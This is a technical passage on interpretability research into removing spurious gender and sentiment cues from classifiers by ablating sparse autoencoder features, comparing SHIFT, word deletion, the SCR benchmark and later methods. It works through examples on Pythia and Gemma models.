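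A linear classifier that took layer 1 as its input and was trained on male professors and female nurses, with gendered words deleted, was 93.7% accurate on the balanced set and 89.2% on the worst group. This result is best compared with SHIFT with retraining, since both methods fit a new head to ambiguous data. Their scores are practically identical, but deletion doesn't require SAEs or a person to inspect 67 features.

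The comparison is uneven because the two classifiers read different layers. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, deletion reached 86.5%, 6.6 points below SHIFT with retraining. The post gives no reason for choosing layer 1. If someone chose it by testing several layers on the balanced set, that choice used disambiguating data, whereas Marks and colleagues chose Pythia's layer using only ambiguous data.

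The words that remain after deletion may explain the drop at layer 4. By that layer, Pythia has had more layers in which to infer gender from names and words like "mother", and to spread that information across the biography. Some of the features that SHIFT ablated detected gendered names, which were not on the deletion list. A longer list might remove the gap at layer 4, although the post does not test one.

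The post also goes a step further and drops the language model's layers altogether. It averages the embeddings of all the tokens in a biography and trains a linear classifier on the average. With $T$ tokens, a weight vector $u$ and an offset $b$, the score is

$$z = b + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u \cdot e(w_t).$$

Each word adds a fixed amount to the sum, regardless of its neighbours or the word order, so "assistant professor" counts as "assistant" plus "professor". This weighted word count was enough to sort nurses from professors. Trained on the ambiguous set with gendered words deleted, it reached 92.7% on balanced data, while an oracle with the same embeddings reached 89%.

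The 92.7% isn't directly comparable with the other scores, because these embeddings came from a different language model after Pythia's worked less well. It also comes from a single random seed. The classifier that never saw a counterexample beat the one that did by 3.7 points, the opposite of what would be expected, which suggests that scores can move by a few points for uninteresting reasons. Word deletion's 0.6-point lead over SHIFT therefore means very little. The word count does show that the intended cue, like most of the proxy, lies on the surface of the text.

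### Working as intended and beating a simpler method

A commenter replying to the post agreed with its main criticism, that a simpler method can match SHIFT on this task if it uses the same knowledge. The commenter then distinguished two things that an experiment like this can establish.

SHIFT worked as intended on the biographies, since the classifier did not go back to the gender rule. That result holds however well deleting gendered words works.

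The second question is whether SHIFT outperforms simpler methods, and the commenter conceded the point. The commenter thinks researchers often underrate this question and are tempted by a quick defence of SHIFT, which is that word deletion happens to work on biographies but would obviously fail on other tasks, while there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail on them too.

The commenter doubted the last part of that defence. Perhaps SHIFT worked on the biographies only because its ablations amounted to deleting gendered words. If so, it would fail wherever deletion fails, and we could not infer from its success here that it would work on harder tasks. The commenter cited the Pythia and Gemma results without embedding features as evidence against this worry, but called them only "very weak evidence" that SHIFT would work more generally. That seems about right, because those results rule out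 only the simplest version of the worry, that SHIFT just edits the embedding table. The later features it ablates may also track particular words.

Marks made the same concession himself in an online discussion of a negative result from Google DeepMind. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found that SAEs did worse than linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. Marks did not count this as evidence against methods like SHIFT, because nobody had read the features and decided which to keep. But he wrote that the word-deletion result showed the biography task was easier than he had thought, and that it lowered his confidence that SHIFT would work on a more complicated spurious correlation.

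More broadly, he concluded that when an obvious method that involves no interpretability does as well as SAEs, the SAE result is less impressive than it seemed, and interpretability is needed less often than researchers believed.

Marks still defends the underlying argument. The biography experiment impressed him because people could remove a known proxy without any labelled data that isolates it, and the only other technique he knew of that could do this was the concept bottleneck. Deleting words also works without such data when the proxy sits in recognisable words, so SHIFT has no advantage in this respect on the biographies. The argument is therefore strong only for proxies that nobody can delete from the text and for which nobody can collect counterexamples. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases arise much in practice, provided developers put as much effort into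 creating data as into interpretability.

### Finding a proxy nobody suspected

The commenter claimed one smaller advantage for SHIFT, that it can reveal a spurious correlation nobody had noticed, whereas deletion requires a developer to know about the correlation beforehand. A developer who had never thought about gender would not write a list of pronouns to delete, but might well notice pronoun features near the top of SHIFT's ranking.

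This is true when the list of words to delete is written in advance, but word-level methods can also search for a proxy. *Models Know Their Shortcuts* uses gradients to estimate how much each token contributes to a biased model's output, and finds that the tokens behind a shortcut stand out without anyone labelling them. The search is easier with the averaged embeddings above, because each word's contribution is $u \cdot e(w)$, so a developer can sort the vocabulary by that number and read the top of the list.

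The list would contain "nurse" as well as "she", so a person would still have to judge which words are irrelevant to the task, as they do with features in SHIFT. They wouldn't have to interpret the words first, though, as they do with features.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAEs at first looked promising for identifying spurious correlations, but that simple methods without SAEs gave similar results. They add that earlier successes with SAEs, including SHIFT, were detailed studies of single examples, with baselines of varying rigour. Marks himself is not sure that interpretability is useful for discovering spurious correlations, and attributes only about 35% of its expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated.

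### Tasks that would tell the two methods apart

A task can separate SHIFT from word deletion only if the proxy is not confined to a short list of words. Suppose that all the nurses' biographies were boastful and all the professors' were modest. A reader would notice the difference, but there would be no particular word to delete. A language model could still combine many words in context into a feature for tone, which SHIFT could then ablate. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) makes the related point that searching through single words and word pairs can find only low-level shortcuts.

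SHIFT could fail even on this task. The SAE might spread boastfulness over dozens of features or leave part of it in the error term. An inspector might also look at passages by boastful people, label the feature "awards" or "business", and keep it as relevant to the task.

Words that indicate both gender and profession, such as "midwife", would make another useful test, because deleting them loses both cues. An ablation can subtract part of the word's vector and leave the rest, so SHIFT has an advantage here in principle, even at the embedding. Real SAE features may not separate the two cues cleanly, however.

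The post calls for tasks that depend on high-level features computed by the model. It suggests improving a deception classifier and running tests on sycophancy in reward models. The commenter thought that an Amazon reviews task, with sentiment and product category as the two cues, might be suitable. Karvonen and colleagues built that task but did not include a word-deletion baseline, and the post reports no experiment on it either. The experiments that prompted the commenter's question about whether SHIFT fails when deletion fails therefore do not answer it.

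A fair comparison would need a harder dataset and equal conditions for both methods. Both should use the same layer, chosen without balanced data, and each should have a newly trained head. The person who writes the deletion list should know as much about the proxy as the person who inspects the features, and should be allowed to use a word-level attribution tool instead of the SAE. Otherwise, SHIFT might win only because the word list was too short.

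Deleting words is not an option with images, but researchers have adapted similar ablations to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) divides the training images by whether the proxy is present, then ablates every SAE feature whose average activation on images with the proxy exceeds its average on the others by more than a chosen threshold. Unlike SHIFT, this method requires a label for the proxy on each image.

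*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) comes closer to SHIFT, although it uses singular vectors (directions computed from the model's own weights) instead of SAE features. The proxy is the background in the Waterbirds pictures. The last four layers of the CLIP model contain 4,096 singular vectors, too many for a person to read, so GPT-5-mini reads a short description of each one and scores from 1 to 5 how strongly it relates to "background" or "location". The method then zeroes the contribution of every vector that scores 3 or more. It needs no image labels, but the prompt names the proxy. The experiment therefore tests the use that Marks values most, removing a known proxy without labelled data that isolates it, but not whether the method can discover an unknown one. The simple baseline here would be to crop or mask the background.

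## A benchmark for removing spurious correlations

SHIFT needs a person to read dozens of features, which makes it too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Researchers usually compare SAEs on how accurately they reconstruct a model's activations and how few features they use to do it. Neither measure shows whether an SAE keeps gender and profession in separate features.

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automated test called spurious correlation removal (SCR). Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included SCR among the eight tests in *SAEBench*, a public suite they ran on more than 200 SAEs. After 22 minutes of setup, SCR takes about six minutes per SAE on a single RTX 3090 graphics card.

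### The procedure and the score

SCR has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on an ambiguous set, such as male professors and female nurses. This is the biased probe.
2. Train a second probe to predict the proxy cue, here gender.
3. Rank the SAE's features by how much they contribute to the gender probe, and select the top $k$.
4. Set those $k$ features to zero and measure the biased probe's accuracy for profession on a balanced set.

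The ranking is simpler than in SHIFT because the probe reads the same layer that the SAE reconstructs. If $w$ is the gender probe's weight vector, a feature with direction $v_i$ and activation $f_i$ adds exactly $f_i\,(v_i \cdot w)$ to the probe's output. The feature's attribution is the difference this makes between the two classes:

$$I_i = (v_i \cdot w)\,(\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-}),$$

where $\bar f_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar f_i^{\,-}$ are the feature's average activations on biographies of women and of men. Suppose one feature has $v_i \cdot w = 0.5$ and averages 2.0 on women and 0.2 on men. Its attribution is 0.9. A second feature with $v_i \cdot w = 2$ that averages 3.0 on both has an attribution of zero, because it adds the same amount to everyone's score.

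Zero ablation makes the test demanding. Pushing a few features to extreme values can often change a model's behaviour, even if many other features also carry the concept. Setting features to zero removes a concept only if the selected set contains nearly all the features that carry it. Profession accuracy then rises only if those features carry little information about profession.

The score is the accuracy that the ablation recovers, divided by the gap between the biased probe and an oracle trained directly on the intended cue:

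$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}.$$

Marks and colleagues' manual experiment gives a worked example. Their Pythia classifier was 61.9% accurate before ablation and 88.5% after it, and the oracle was 93.0% accurate:

$$\frac{88.5 - 61.9}{93.0 - 61.9} = \frac{26.6}{31.1} = 0.86.$$

The ablation therefore recovered 86% of the accuracy that the classifier had lost by relying on gender. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a negative score means that the ablation lowered accuracy. The neuron skyline on Gemma, for example, scores about -0.10.

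Dividing by the gap lets researchers average over tasks of different difficulty, but the score leaves out two things that mattered on the biographies. The first is worst-group accuracy. On Pythia, the features people chose and those the skyline chose both score 0.86, although they differed by 13 points on this measure.

The other is retraining, which SCR omits: it applies the old probe to the ablated activations. On Gemma, SHIFT's ablations alone score 0.30 by this formula, but a new classification head trained on the same ablated activations scores 1.00. A low SCR score can therefore mean that the SAE failed to separate the cues, or only that the old probe no longer suits the activations.

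### Proxy labels in place of a person

The 2024 paper tested two replacements for the human inspector. The first, which was close to SHIFT, ranked features by their contribution to the biased probe and then used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to identify those unrelated to the intended cue. For each feature, the model received the five passages that activated it most and the words it promoted, then rated how strongly the feature related to each concept on a list, using a scale from 0 to 4.

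Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the judge's prompt where its labels differed from theirs. Agreement then reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They considered this adequate, though the judge still tended to miss real connections.

The second replacement is the gender probe described above. SAEBench uses this version to avoid the judge's cost and possible biases.

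SCR is therefore a different kind of test from SHIFT, because its second probe can pick out gender alone only if it has gender labels on biographies where gender and profession vary separately. SHIFT is meant for cases where such data is unavailable. Karvonen and colleagues note that selecting features this way corresponds to Marks and colleagues' feature skyline.

A high SCR score means that a small set of features encodes most of the proxy and little of the intended cue, and that someone with labels for the proxy can find that set. A person reading the features might still not discover the proxy, because an SAE could score 1 even if its gender features made no sense to any reader.

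Some evidence suggests that this rarely happens. Across SAEs, scores with and without the language-model judge correlated at 0.81, and the judge rated most of the features selected with proxy labels as interpretable. However, the judge's prompt named the concepts in advance, and recognising that a feature fits the label "gender" is easier than realising from a list of features that gender is the problem.

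The 2024 experiments also show that the test depends little on which cue is the intended one. Pythia's probes relied mostly on gender, as in the original experiment, but Gemma's relied mostly on profession. This left little room to improve Gemma's profession accuracy, so the experimenters reversed the task, ablating profession features and measuring the improvement in gender accuracy. The table gives the best result from any SAE, in per cent.

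| Model and professions | Cue ablated | Gender accuracy, before → after | Profession accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor/nurse | Gender | 77 → 52 | 72 → 91 |
| Pythia-70M, architect/journalist | Gender | 86 → 53 | 63 → 88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor/nurse | Profession | 64 → 83 | 86 → 65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect/journalist | Profession | 69 → 94 | 80 → 55 |

A biased probe's accuracies on gender and profession can't average more than 75%, because the two cues conflict on half of the balanced set, where each prediction can match only one of them. All four probes started within a percentage point of that limit, but they differed in how often their predictions matched gender rather than profession in the conflicting cases.

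That division depended on training details unrelated to the task. With a large batch size (the number of examples per training step), Gemma's probe barely used gender and scored below 55% for gender. With a smaller batch, it learned a mixture of the two cues. Marks and colleagues' Gemma classifier, which was trained differently, relied mainly on gender.

### Professions and product reviews

SAEBench averages over several tasks so that one unusual pair of classes does not determine the result. Four of the tasks use biographies, with gender as the proxy. Their class pairs are professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, and attorney and teacher.

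The other four use Amazon reviews. The intended cue is the product category and the proxy is whether the review is positive or negative. The category pairs are books versus CDs, software versus electronics, pet supplies versus office products, and industrial goods versus toys. In the ambiguous set, one category appears only with positive reviews and the other only with negative ones. Karvonen and colleagues looked for class pairs on which a biased probe reached at least 60% accuracy for both cues, since ablation has nothing to correct if the probe doesn't use the proxy.

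Sentiment is a useful contrast with gender because no short list of words captures it. Product category is also harder to detect than profession. Probes on Pythia-70M identified it so poorly that the 2024 paper ran the Amazon task only on Gemma. The main differences between SAE types on that task were similar to those on the biographies.

### Which SAEs separate the cues best

SAEBench compares seven types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. TopK fixes that number, the original ReLU type penalises the total size of the activations, and JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested sets of features, where the smaller sets contain general features and the larger sets add more specific ones.

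On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had the highest SCR scores and ReLU SAEs the lowest. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs outperform other types by 30% to 40% on their clearest metrics, including SCR, which is enough to matter when choosing an SAE. The usual measures would not have shown this advantage, because Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly less accurately than TopK SAEs with the same number of active features.

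The advantage did not appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent concepts such as professions too weakly for this kind of test. If so, results on small models are unreliable for choosing which SAE to use on a large one.

Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction for every type of SAE, but lowered the SCR score for most types at a fixed number of ablations. Scores also fell with size in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million features. Matryoshka SAEs were the main exception, and their scores generally rose with size.

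One likely reason is *feature splitting*. A small SAE may have one feature for women, while a large one has separate features for women's first names, female athletes and mothers, so 20 ablations cover less of the concept. A related problem is *feature absorption*. If a large SAE has a feature for "actress", the general "woman" feature can stay inactive on that word, which reduces the number of active features. Ablating the "woman" feature then leaves the gender information in "actress" intact. Both problems also affect a person using SHIFT, who has more features to find and may trust a general feature that has unexplained gaps.

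Most types of SAE still did worse at the larger size when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of ablated features from 5 to 500. This suggests that the decline is not simply due to 20 features being a smaller share of a larger SAE. ReLU SAEs also improved in this test, as Matryoshka SAEs did, but from a much lower starting point.

SCR also becomes less relevant to manual work as the number of ablations grows. An SAE that needs 500 ablations to remove gender is of little use for SHIFT, even if it scores well. SAEBench reports its main results for 20 features, which a person could reasonably inspect. The ranking of SAE types was about the same from 5 to 50 features but did not hold at 500.

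The score also depends on the number of features active at once, known as $L_0$. In the 2024 experiments, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored best with between 20 and 100 active features. SAEBench also found moderate values best for SCR and recommends 50 to 150 as a compromise across its tests. Training for longer mattered less, since the first tenth of training in the 2024 experiments produced 85% of the final score on average.

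To check the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a normal Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights. The SAEs from the normal model scored much higher on SCR, as they should if the score reflects concepts the model has learned.

### Gains from newer kinds of SAE

Several groups have since used SCR, or SHIFT itself, to show that a new SAE is better. In SCR, one point of accuracy changes the score by 0.03 when the gap to the oracle is 31 points, as in the Pythia example, and by 0.10 when the gap is 10 points. On 1,000 test examples, the number SAEBench uses, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Averaging over eight tasks reduces this noise, and testing every SAE on the same examples cancels some of it, but retraining the same SAE from a different random start adds more variation. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 from a single run is therefore weak evidence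 that one SAE is better than another.

**Masked regularisation.** In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replace 30% of the words or word parts in the training text with "..." before the language model reads it, then train the SAE on the resulting activations. They do this to break up words that usually occur together, since these encourage absorption. The table shows SCR scores for Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 features, trained with and without masking.

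| Model | Training | $L_0$ = 20 | $L_0$ = 40 | $L_0$ = 80 | $L_0$ = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Pythia-160M | Masked | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Masked | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Masking's largest gain in the table is 0.12, on Pythia at $L_0$ = 160. This overstates the practical benefit, because ordinary training does unusually badly at that setting and a developer could choose another $L_0$. When each method uses its best $L_0$, masking improves the score by less than 0.02 on either model. The values are single measurements without error bars, and the score for ordinary training on Gemma jumps by 0.08 between neighbouring columns. Masking may make the choice of $L_0$ less critical, but these results do not establish that it separates cues better than ordinary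 training when both use their best setting.

The absolute scores are also low. Matryoshka SAEs were the best type in SAEBench, but none of them recovered more than a third of the accuracy lost to the proxy. The 0.86 from the manual Pythia experiment came from one pair of professions and 55 ablations spread over the whole model, whereas SCR uses a single SAE at one layer and harder tasks.

**Aligned training.** An SAE has one direction for detecting each feature and another for writing it back into the activations, and ordinary training lets the two diverge. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) requires their inner product to equal 1 for every feature. This almost eliminates "dead" features, which never activate and made up about 20% of the features in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features.

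Aligned training has a mixed effect on SCR. With 65,000 features, it beat ordinary training at every $L_0$ on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B it was slightly worse up to an $L_0$ of about 110 and increasingly better above that. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more as the SAE becomes more selective, but the gain is largest at high $L_0$, where more features are active and the SAE is less selective. Much of that gain is also above the $L_0$ range that people normally use. Most of their experiments use ReLU SAEs, which did worst on SCR in SAEBench, so beating that baseline doesn't show an improvement on Matryoshka SAEs.

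Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts learn partly different features. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combine several SAEs by either *naive bagging*, which averages the reconstructions of independently trained SAEs, or *boosting*, which trains each new SAE on whatever the previous ones failed to reconstruct. They report that ensembles remove spurious correlations better than a single SAE. They also compared the ensembles with a demanding baseline, one larger SAE with the same total number of features and similar sparsity.

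Boosting is more interesting than bagging for SHIFT because it turns part of the error term into features that a person can read and ablate. Bagging can produce several copies of the same gender feature, as Gadgil and colleagues point out, and someone removing gender would have to find all of them.

The largest reported gain comes from training an SAE on text from the relevant domain. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from a large corpus, then trained general SAEs for Pythia-70M further on that text. Using these specialised SAEs in SHIFT raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5%.

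A gain of that size matters, particularly on the worst group, which SCR ignores. The specialised training is also practical, since it needs a few examples from the domain but no labels and no knowledge of the proxy. The evaluation is further from practical use, because it selected features using labels rather than human judgement. Muhamed and colleagues ranked the features by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, tried ablating between 1 and 200, and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on a development set. The 12.5% therefore measures the benefit of specialised SAEs to someone who can already identify the gender features from labels. It does not show whether specialised SAEs make those features easier for a person to recognise.

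### A faster method on the original biographies

In June 2026, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, returned to the nurse and professor task with a person choosing the features again. Their method, CircuitLasso, replaces SHIFT's gradient calculations with a single regression. They average each SAE feature at one layer over the tokens of a biography, which gives a vector $z$, and fit a linear classifier $A$ to the profession labels $y$:

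$$\min_A \; \mathcal{L}(y, A^\top z) + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1.$$

The penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes most of them towards zero. A person inspects the features with the largest weights and sets those related to gender to zero. The classifier can then be used as it is or retrained on the remaining features.

SHIFT leaves the SAE's error term in place, whereas CircuitLasso's classifier takes only the SAE's features as input. This difference could affect the result, because the classifier can't use any gender information in the error term, or any information there that would help with its task.

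The table gives profession accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on the balanced set. The SHIFT and CircuitLasso results include retraining.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| Linear probe on SAE features | 84.0 / 70.0 | 90.5 / 87.5 | 95.0 / 91.0 |
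| SHIFT | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Oracle | 93.0 / 91.4 | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

CircuitLasso's profession accuracy is about one point higher than SHIFT's on each model, which is too small a difference to matter. When Marks and colleagues ran SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B, it reached 95.0% for profession and 92.9% for the worst group, practically the same as CircuitLasso. SHIFT's score therefore varied between runs by about as much as the two methods differ. Yin and colleagues claim only comparable accuracy and treat any advantage as a side benefit.

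Without retraining the probe, profession accuracy on Gemma-2-2B was 72.8% with SHIFT and 77.5% with CircuitLasso, which correspond to SCR scores of 0.13 and 0.31. Retraining reduces CircuitLasso's lead from 4.7 percentage points to 0.9. A benchmark that never retrains the probe can therefore exaggerate differences that a developer would remove with a minute or two of extra computation.

The main claim is that CircuitLasso is faster than SHIFT. Without retraining, SHIFT took 258 seconds to find and ablate the features on Pythia, 371 on Gemma-2-2B and 908 on Gemma-2-9B. CircuitLasso took 37, 47 and 107 seconds, which is seven to eight times faster. This saves at most 13 minutes on these models, and the times exclude the hours a person may spend reading features. CircuitLasso reduces that work by only about a sixth, for example from 71 features to 59 on Gemma-2-9B. The speed would matter more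 on much larger models or for someone checking many classifiers.

The results for the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, also suggest that this task is nearly saturated. Concept bottleneck probing, which uses no SAE, equals CircuitLasso on the worst group and beats SHIFT. All four corrected classifiers are within about a point of the oracle on both measures, and several are above it.

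## Whether ablation removes only the concept it targets

An ablation can remove gender completely from a profession classifier without doing harm, because the classifier does not need it. A general-purpose language model needs gender for tasks such as translating a sentence about Alison, where it has to recognise a woman's name, but it should not treat every nurse as a woman. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2026) tested whether ablating SAE features in Google's Gemma-2-9B could reduce stereotypes about professions and leave the model able to recognise race and gender from names.

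The bias in this experiment comes from pretraining, when Gemma learned from a huge amount of general text. Gemma was never trained on labelled examples in which two cues always agreed, and it has no classification head to retrain. The experiment therefore shows how selective ablation is, but not whether ablation can determine which of two cues a model learns.

### Names, professions and education levels

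Each prompt listed eight words, and Gemma gave a label after each one. In two tasks, it labelled first names by race or gender. In the other three, it labelled professions by race, gender or level of education. Shan and Mueller used 41 professions and 400 names, with 50 names for each combination of four races and two genders. Before any ablation, Gemma's labels for the names were 94.9% accurate for race and 87.3% accurate for gender.

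There is no correct answer to the question of which race an engineer belongs to. For professions, Shan and Mueller instead measured how far the model's answers were from a reference distribution. If $P(c)$ is the share of answers that give a profession the label $c$, and $R(c)$ is the reference share, the bias is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_c P(c) \log_2 \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}.$$

The reference distribution is an equal split for race and gender, and the actual distribution in US labour statistics for education. The reported figures imply a base-2 scale, on which a model that labels every nurse "Female" scores 1 for nurses and one that splits them evenly scores 0. The maximum for race is 2 because there are four races. Gemma averaged 0.686 for gender, 0.910 for race and 1.692 for education.

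A model that answered at random would also have a bias score close to 0, so a drop in the score means little unless name accuracy stays high. The scores are coarse because the prompts included each profession only eight times. If one of eight answers for nurses changes from "Female" to "Male", the score drops from 1 to 0.46.

### Attribution and correlation as selection rules

Shan and Mueller compared two main rules for choosing which features to ablate. *Attribution* ranks features by their indirect effect on the probability of the model's answer, estimated with integrated gradients as in SHIFT. *Correlation* ranks them by how closely their activation follows a category, such as whether the label is "Asian". With either rule, they set the top 100 features in each layer to zero at the last token before the label, without anyone judging the features first.

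Selecting features by correlation can give completely different results from selecting them by attribution. A feature that is active whenever the label is "Female" has a high correlation, but its attribution is zero if later layers don't use it. A feature can also have a high attribution and no correlation if it is equally active on every profession and always pushes the answer towards "Male".

The table shows the results. Bias is the average over professions, and lower is better.

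| Task used to select features | Rule | Name accuracy (%) | Profession bias | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race: no ablation | – | 94.9 | 0.910 | – |
| Race from names | Attribution | 92.9 | 0.599 | -34.2% |
| Race from names | Correlation | 95.2 | 1.125 | +23.6% |
| Race of professions | Attribution | 94.3 | 0.700 | -23.1% |
| Race of professions | Correlation | 81.1 | 1.011 | +11.1% |
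| Gender: no ablation | – | 87.3 | 0.686 | – |
| Gender from names | Attribution | 88.0 | 0.644 | -6.1% |
| Gender from names | Correlation | 87.5 | 0.656 | -4.4% |
| Gender of professions | Attribution | 87.3 | 0.662 | -3.5% |
| Gender of professions | Correlation | 87.6 | 0.690 | +0.6% |
| Education: no ablation | – | – | 1.692 | – |
| Education of professions | Attribution | – | 2.969 | +75.5% |
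| Education of professions | Correlation | – | 1.172 | -30.7% |

The best result was for race, where ablating the features with the highest attribution on the names task removed a third of the bias and lowered name accuracy by two points. However, bias fell sharply for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters.

The gender results are much weaker than the percentages suggest. Almost every profession's score was unchanged, and the largest drops that Shan and Mueller report are 0.59 for cooks and 0.54 each for CEOs and supervisors. One changed answer out of seven or eight would produce a drop of that size, so the whole 6.1% reduction may come from about three changed answers.

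Several ablations reduced accuracy or increased bias. Ablating the correlation features from the task on race and professions lowered name accuracy by almost 14 points. The full results show that it also increased bias by 11.1%, although the paper's main text describes a minimal improvement. Shan and Mueller also ablated only the features that both rules selected, which they thought might represent the bias most precisely. With features from the task on race and names, this nearly doubled race bias, to 1.784 out of a possible 2.

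Correlation was the better rule for education. After the attribution ablation, Gemma answered "Bachelor" for most professions regardless of what they require, which Shan and Mueller call prior collapse. Its answers for teachers went from 75% Bachelor and 25% Master to 100% Bachelor. The correlation ablation brought Gemma's answers closer to the labour statistics on average, but not for every profession. Before ablation, Gemma labelled lawyers "Doctoral" every time, which is reasonable because the job usually requires a professional doctorate in the United States. After the correlation ablation, it did so only 43% of the time.

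### How selective the ablations were

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and legitimate recognition rely on independent mechanisms. The race result supports a partial separation, since bias fell by a third while recognition barely changed. Other results suggest the ablations were not very specific to their target concept.

Ablating attribution features from the education task lowered gender bias to 0.619, further than ablating any set of features chosen for gender did. Ablating attribution features chosen for the gender of professions raised education bias from 1.692 to 2.266.

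The attribution ablations also damaged the output. Shan and Mueller measured its perplexity, which is how poorly another language model, GPT-2 Large, predicts the text. Perplexity rose by 30% on average after attribution ablations and by 4% after correlation ablations, although the best race ablation raised it by only 3.4%. On the task that pairs race with professions, an average of 26% of the labels after ablation were not valid races, and the analysis excludes them.

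The features with the highest attribution respond to dates, numbers, technical terms and program code. Shan and Mueller suggest that Gemma associates formal language with competence, and competence with particular groups. A simpler possibility is that these features help produce a strictly formatted list, which would also explain the rise in perplexity. In a check that reversed the format, so that the prompt asked for the label before the word, every race ablation raised race bias and reduced name accuracy.

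The most encouraging evidence comes from Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun contradicts the stereotype for the occupation. Ablating attribution features raised accuracy on those 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%, and overall accuracy rose too. But ablating correlation features raised it to 78.6% on the same 240, and ablating the features on both lists raised it to 78.3%, so the choice of selection rule hardly mattered here. Shan and Mueller report no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the gain depends on using a selection rule at all.

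### When several features share a concept

An ablation can miss part of its target because the SAE has divided the concept among several features. Let the horizontal axis stand for gender and the vertical axis for profession, and suppose that a female nurse's biography has the activation $(1.92, 1)$. An SAE might write this as the sum of three features, each with an activation of 1:

- "she", with direction $(0.96, 0.28)$
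- women's first names, with direction $(0.96, -0.28)$
- nursing, with direction $(0, 1)$

Ablating only the "she" feature leaves $(0.96, 0.72)$. Half of the gender component remains, and the profession component has shrunk by 28% even though the nursing feature was not ablated. Ablating both gender features leaves $(0, 1)$, as intended. If the model is still training, it can also learn to use whatever part of the concept remains, which a later section covers.

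*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports feature splitting in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. One SAE had separate features for words that begin with a capital L and words that begin with a lowercase l. The paper describes splitting as manageable because both features are easy to find.

Feature absorption is harder to spot. The same paper describes a feature that is active on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" carries the first-letter information instead. It is only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main feature, but it is about five times as active on "short" as the main feature is on other S words, so it contributes a similar amount.

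Two ablations confirmed that the "short" feature had absorbed information about the first letter. Ablating this feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but ablating it had no significant effect once the "starts with S" component was removed from its direction. Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones.

As in the earlier example of "actress", ablating the general feature misses the absorbed cases. Ablating the specific feature as well would cover those cases, but it would also remove everything else that feature represents, here the word "short" itself.

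### When one feature carries two concepts

An SAE can also merge two concepts because it has too few features to represent them separately. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the simplest case, an SAE with one feature for two concepts whose directions are at right angles. The second concept never appears without the first. For illustration, call the concepts "woman" and "nurse". In one of their settings, the activation is $(1, 0)$ (a woman who is not a nurse) 30% of the time, $(1, 1)$ (a female nurse) 10% of the time, and $(0, 0)$ otherwise.

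If the feature has the direction $v = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, the SAE reconstructs an activation $x$ as $(x \cdot v)v$, with a squared error of $\lVert x \rVert^2 - (x \cdot v)^2$. The best direction therefore maximises

$$0.3\cos^2\theta + 0.1(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2,$$

which gives $\tan 2\theta = 2/3$ and $v \approx (0.96, 0.29)$. The feature mostly represents "woman", but it includes some "nurse" because this lowers the average error. Adding a sparsity penalty did not change the best direction.

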